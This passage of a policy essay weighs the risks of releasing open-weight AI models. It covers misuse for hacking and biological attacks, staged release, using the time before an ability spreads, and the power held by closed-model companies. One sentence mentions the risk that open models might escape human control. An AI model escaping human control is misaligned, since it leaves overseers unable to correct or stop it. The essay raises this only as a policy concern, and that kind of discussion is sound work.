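How quickly a government responds is therefore crucial. Suppose the first recognised attack came as soon as AI had doubled an attack's deadliness, and a ban followed a year later. If progress was slow, with deadliness doubling every six months, the models available by then would make attacks eight times as deadly as they were without AI, and the ban could still prevent most of the rise. If deadliness doubled every month, the models would already make attacks far more than a thousand times as deadly.

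An emergency order could come much faster than a year, but no official could use one to get GLM-5.3 turned off. The US government could enforce its June order because Anthropic was an American company that could turn off its own models.

Alexander's conclusion is therefore strongest for harm that repeats, grows slowly and responds to ordinary defences, and weakest for a rare attack that does irreversible damage, where a mistake would also kill the most people. His objection to wasting political influence applies mainly to campaigns for bans. He does not object to policies that are worthwhile for other reasons and happen to make open release harder, and governments have several options between a ban and doing nothing.

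### Releasing models in stages

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tiered release, in which a developer opens a model further as evidence of its safety grows. Its best argument is that this delays the irreversible step while still giving researchers and defenders many of the benefits of openness early. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the think tank's researchers Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, adds that technical safeguards, better-prepared societies and new standards could make open models safer.

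How well tiered access works depends largely on whether the people in each tier receive the weights or use the model on the developer's computers. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. If each organisation with a copy has, say, a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred. Keeping the model on the developer's computers avoids this risk, but users can't keep their data on their own machines or modify the model freely.

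A developer also has to keep the early tiers in place long enough to learn something. Z.AI used a form of staged release for GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners two weeks with the model, but many companies take longer than that to install a fix. If a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime, the developer gains little by waiting longer.

### Using the adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should expect dangerous AI abilities to spread. Abilities become cheaper to reproduce every year, so permanently keeping one from spreading widely would take increasingly intrusive controls. Toner wants governments and companies to strengthen their defences during the adaptation buffer, the time before an ability spreads.

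The buffer is more useful when those defences take less time. Nearly five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A browser maker can fix a flaw and update most users in that time. A hospital that takes six months to install fixes would finish about a month late, and a country that needed three years to prepare for a new virus would have had about a seventh of the time it needed.

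Toner's approach doesn't rule out restrictions that give people more time to prepare. Delaying a release by six months would more than double a five-month buffer, if no competitor released a similar model first. But the delay helps only if people use it. If a government keeps a model private and then puts off its plans for screening DNA orders, it will face the same danger later.

This also means that governments do not have to wait for an attack to be warned if a test of a closed model has already shown what open models will probably be able to do some months later. Alexander expects aligned closed models, about six months ahead of open ones, to help people prepare for the risk that open models might escape human control. That lead could also help against misuse, but politicians would have to act on a test result, which Alexander thinks they rarely do.

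### If nobody can stop the spread

Uren went further than Toner in his June article, calling the effort to keep dangerous models away from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and telling governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. He wrote that they should spend less effort on export bans and strong guardrails and more on securing government and business computers. The case of the hacker in Addis Ababa supports this advice, because a model often cannot distinguish criminal hacking from honest security work without information about the user's intent.

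A month later Uren expected governments to try to restrict open weights anyway. He suspected that frequent releases of highly capable open models were ending, because the Chinese government would not stay comfortable letting anyone use them to cause chaos. Developers have kept releasing open weights since then. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, after China had proposed its near-automatic licences.

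China could still tighten those rules, and a few governments could slow the spread considerably, because few companies can afford to train a leading model. Uren is right that governments cannot recover models already published. His advice is also more practical against hacking than against biological attacks, which have no quick fix.

### Who would control closed models

Restricting open weights would leave more power with the companies that run closed models. The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders do not notice. Alexander worries about personal independence, because a company can change or withdraw a hosted model, while an open model can belong to its user. He compares the user of a hosted model to a serf and the owner of an open one to a free farmer.

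The June order, a letter from one government to one company, cut off customers around the world from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Someone with a downloaded model would have kept working. Hosted models are safer against misuse because they can be switched off, but this also makes their users dependent on whoever can do so.

Open weights spread this power only partly. Most people who download a model cannot afford to train its successor, so they still depend on a developer to publish one. But they can keep the version they have, and several hosting companies can compete to run it. Rules limited to a few dangerous abilities would preserve much of this independence, because ordinary open models could remain available.

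Users can also turn to another country's models. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, but would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to build on Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese, and that Airbnb, DoorDash and Thomson Reuters already use Chinese models for some of their work.

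An American ban on Chinese models would make those companies switch, perhaps to American open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. It would not affect criminals in other countries, or those in the United States who ignored it. Limiting dangerous abilities would therefore require at least the United States and China to take part. Amodei thinks the two might agree on preventing biological weapons, because China would be in danger too. In September the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI.
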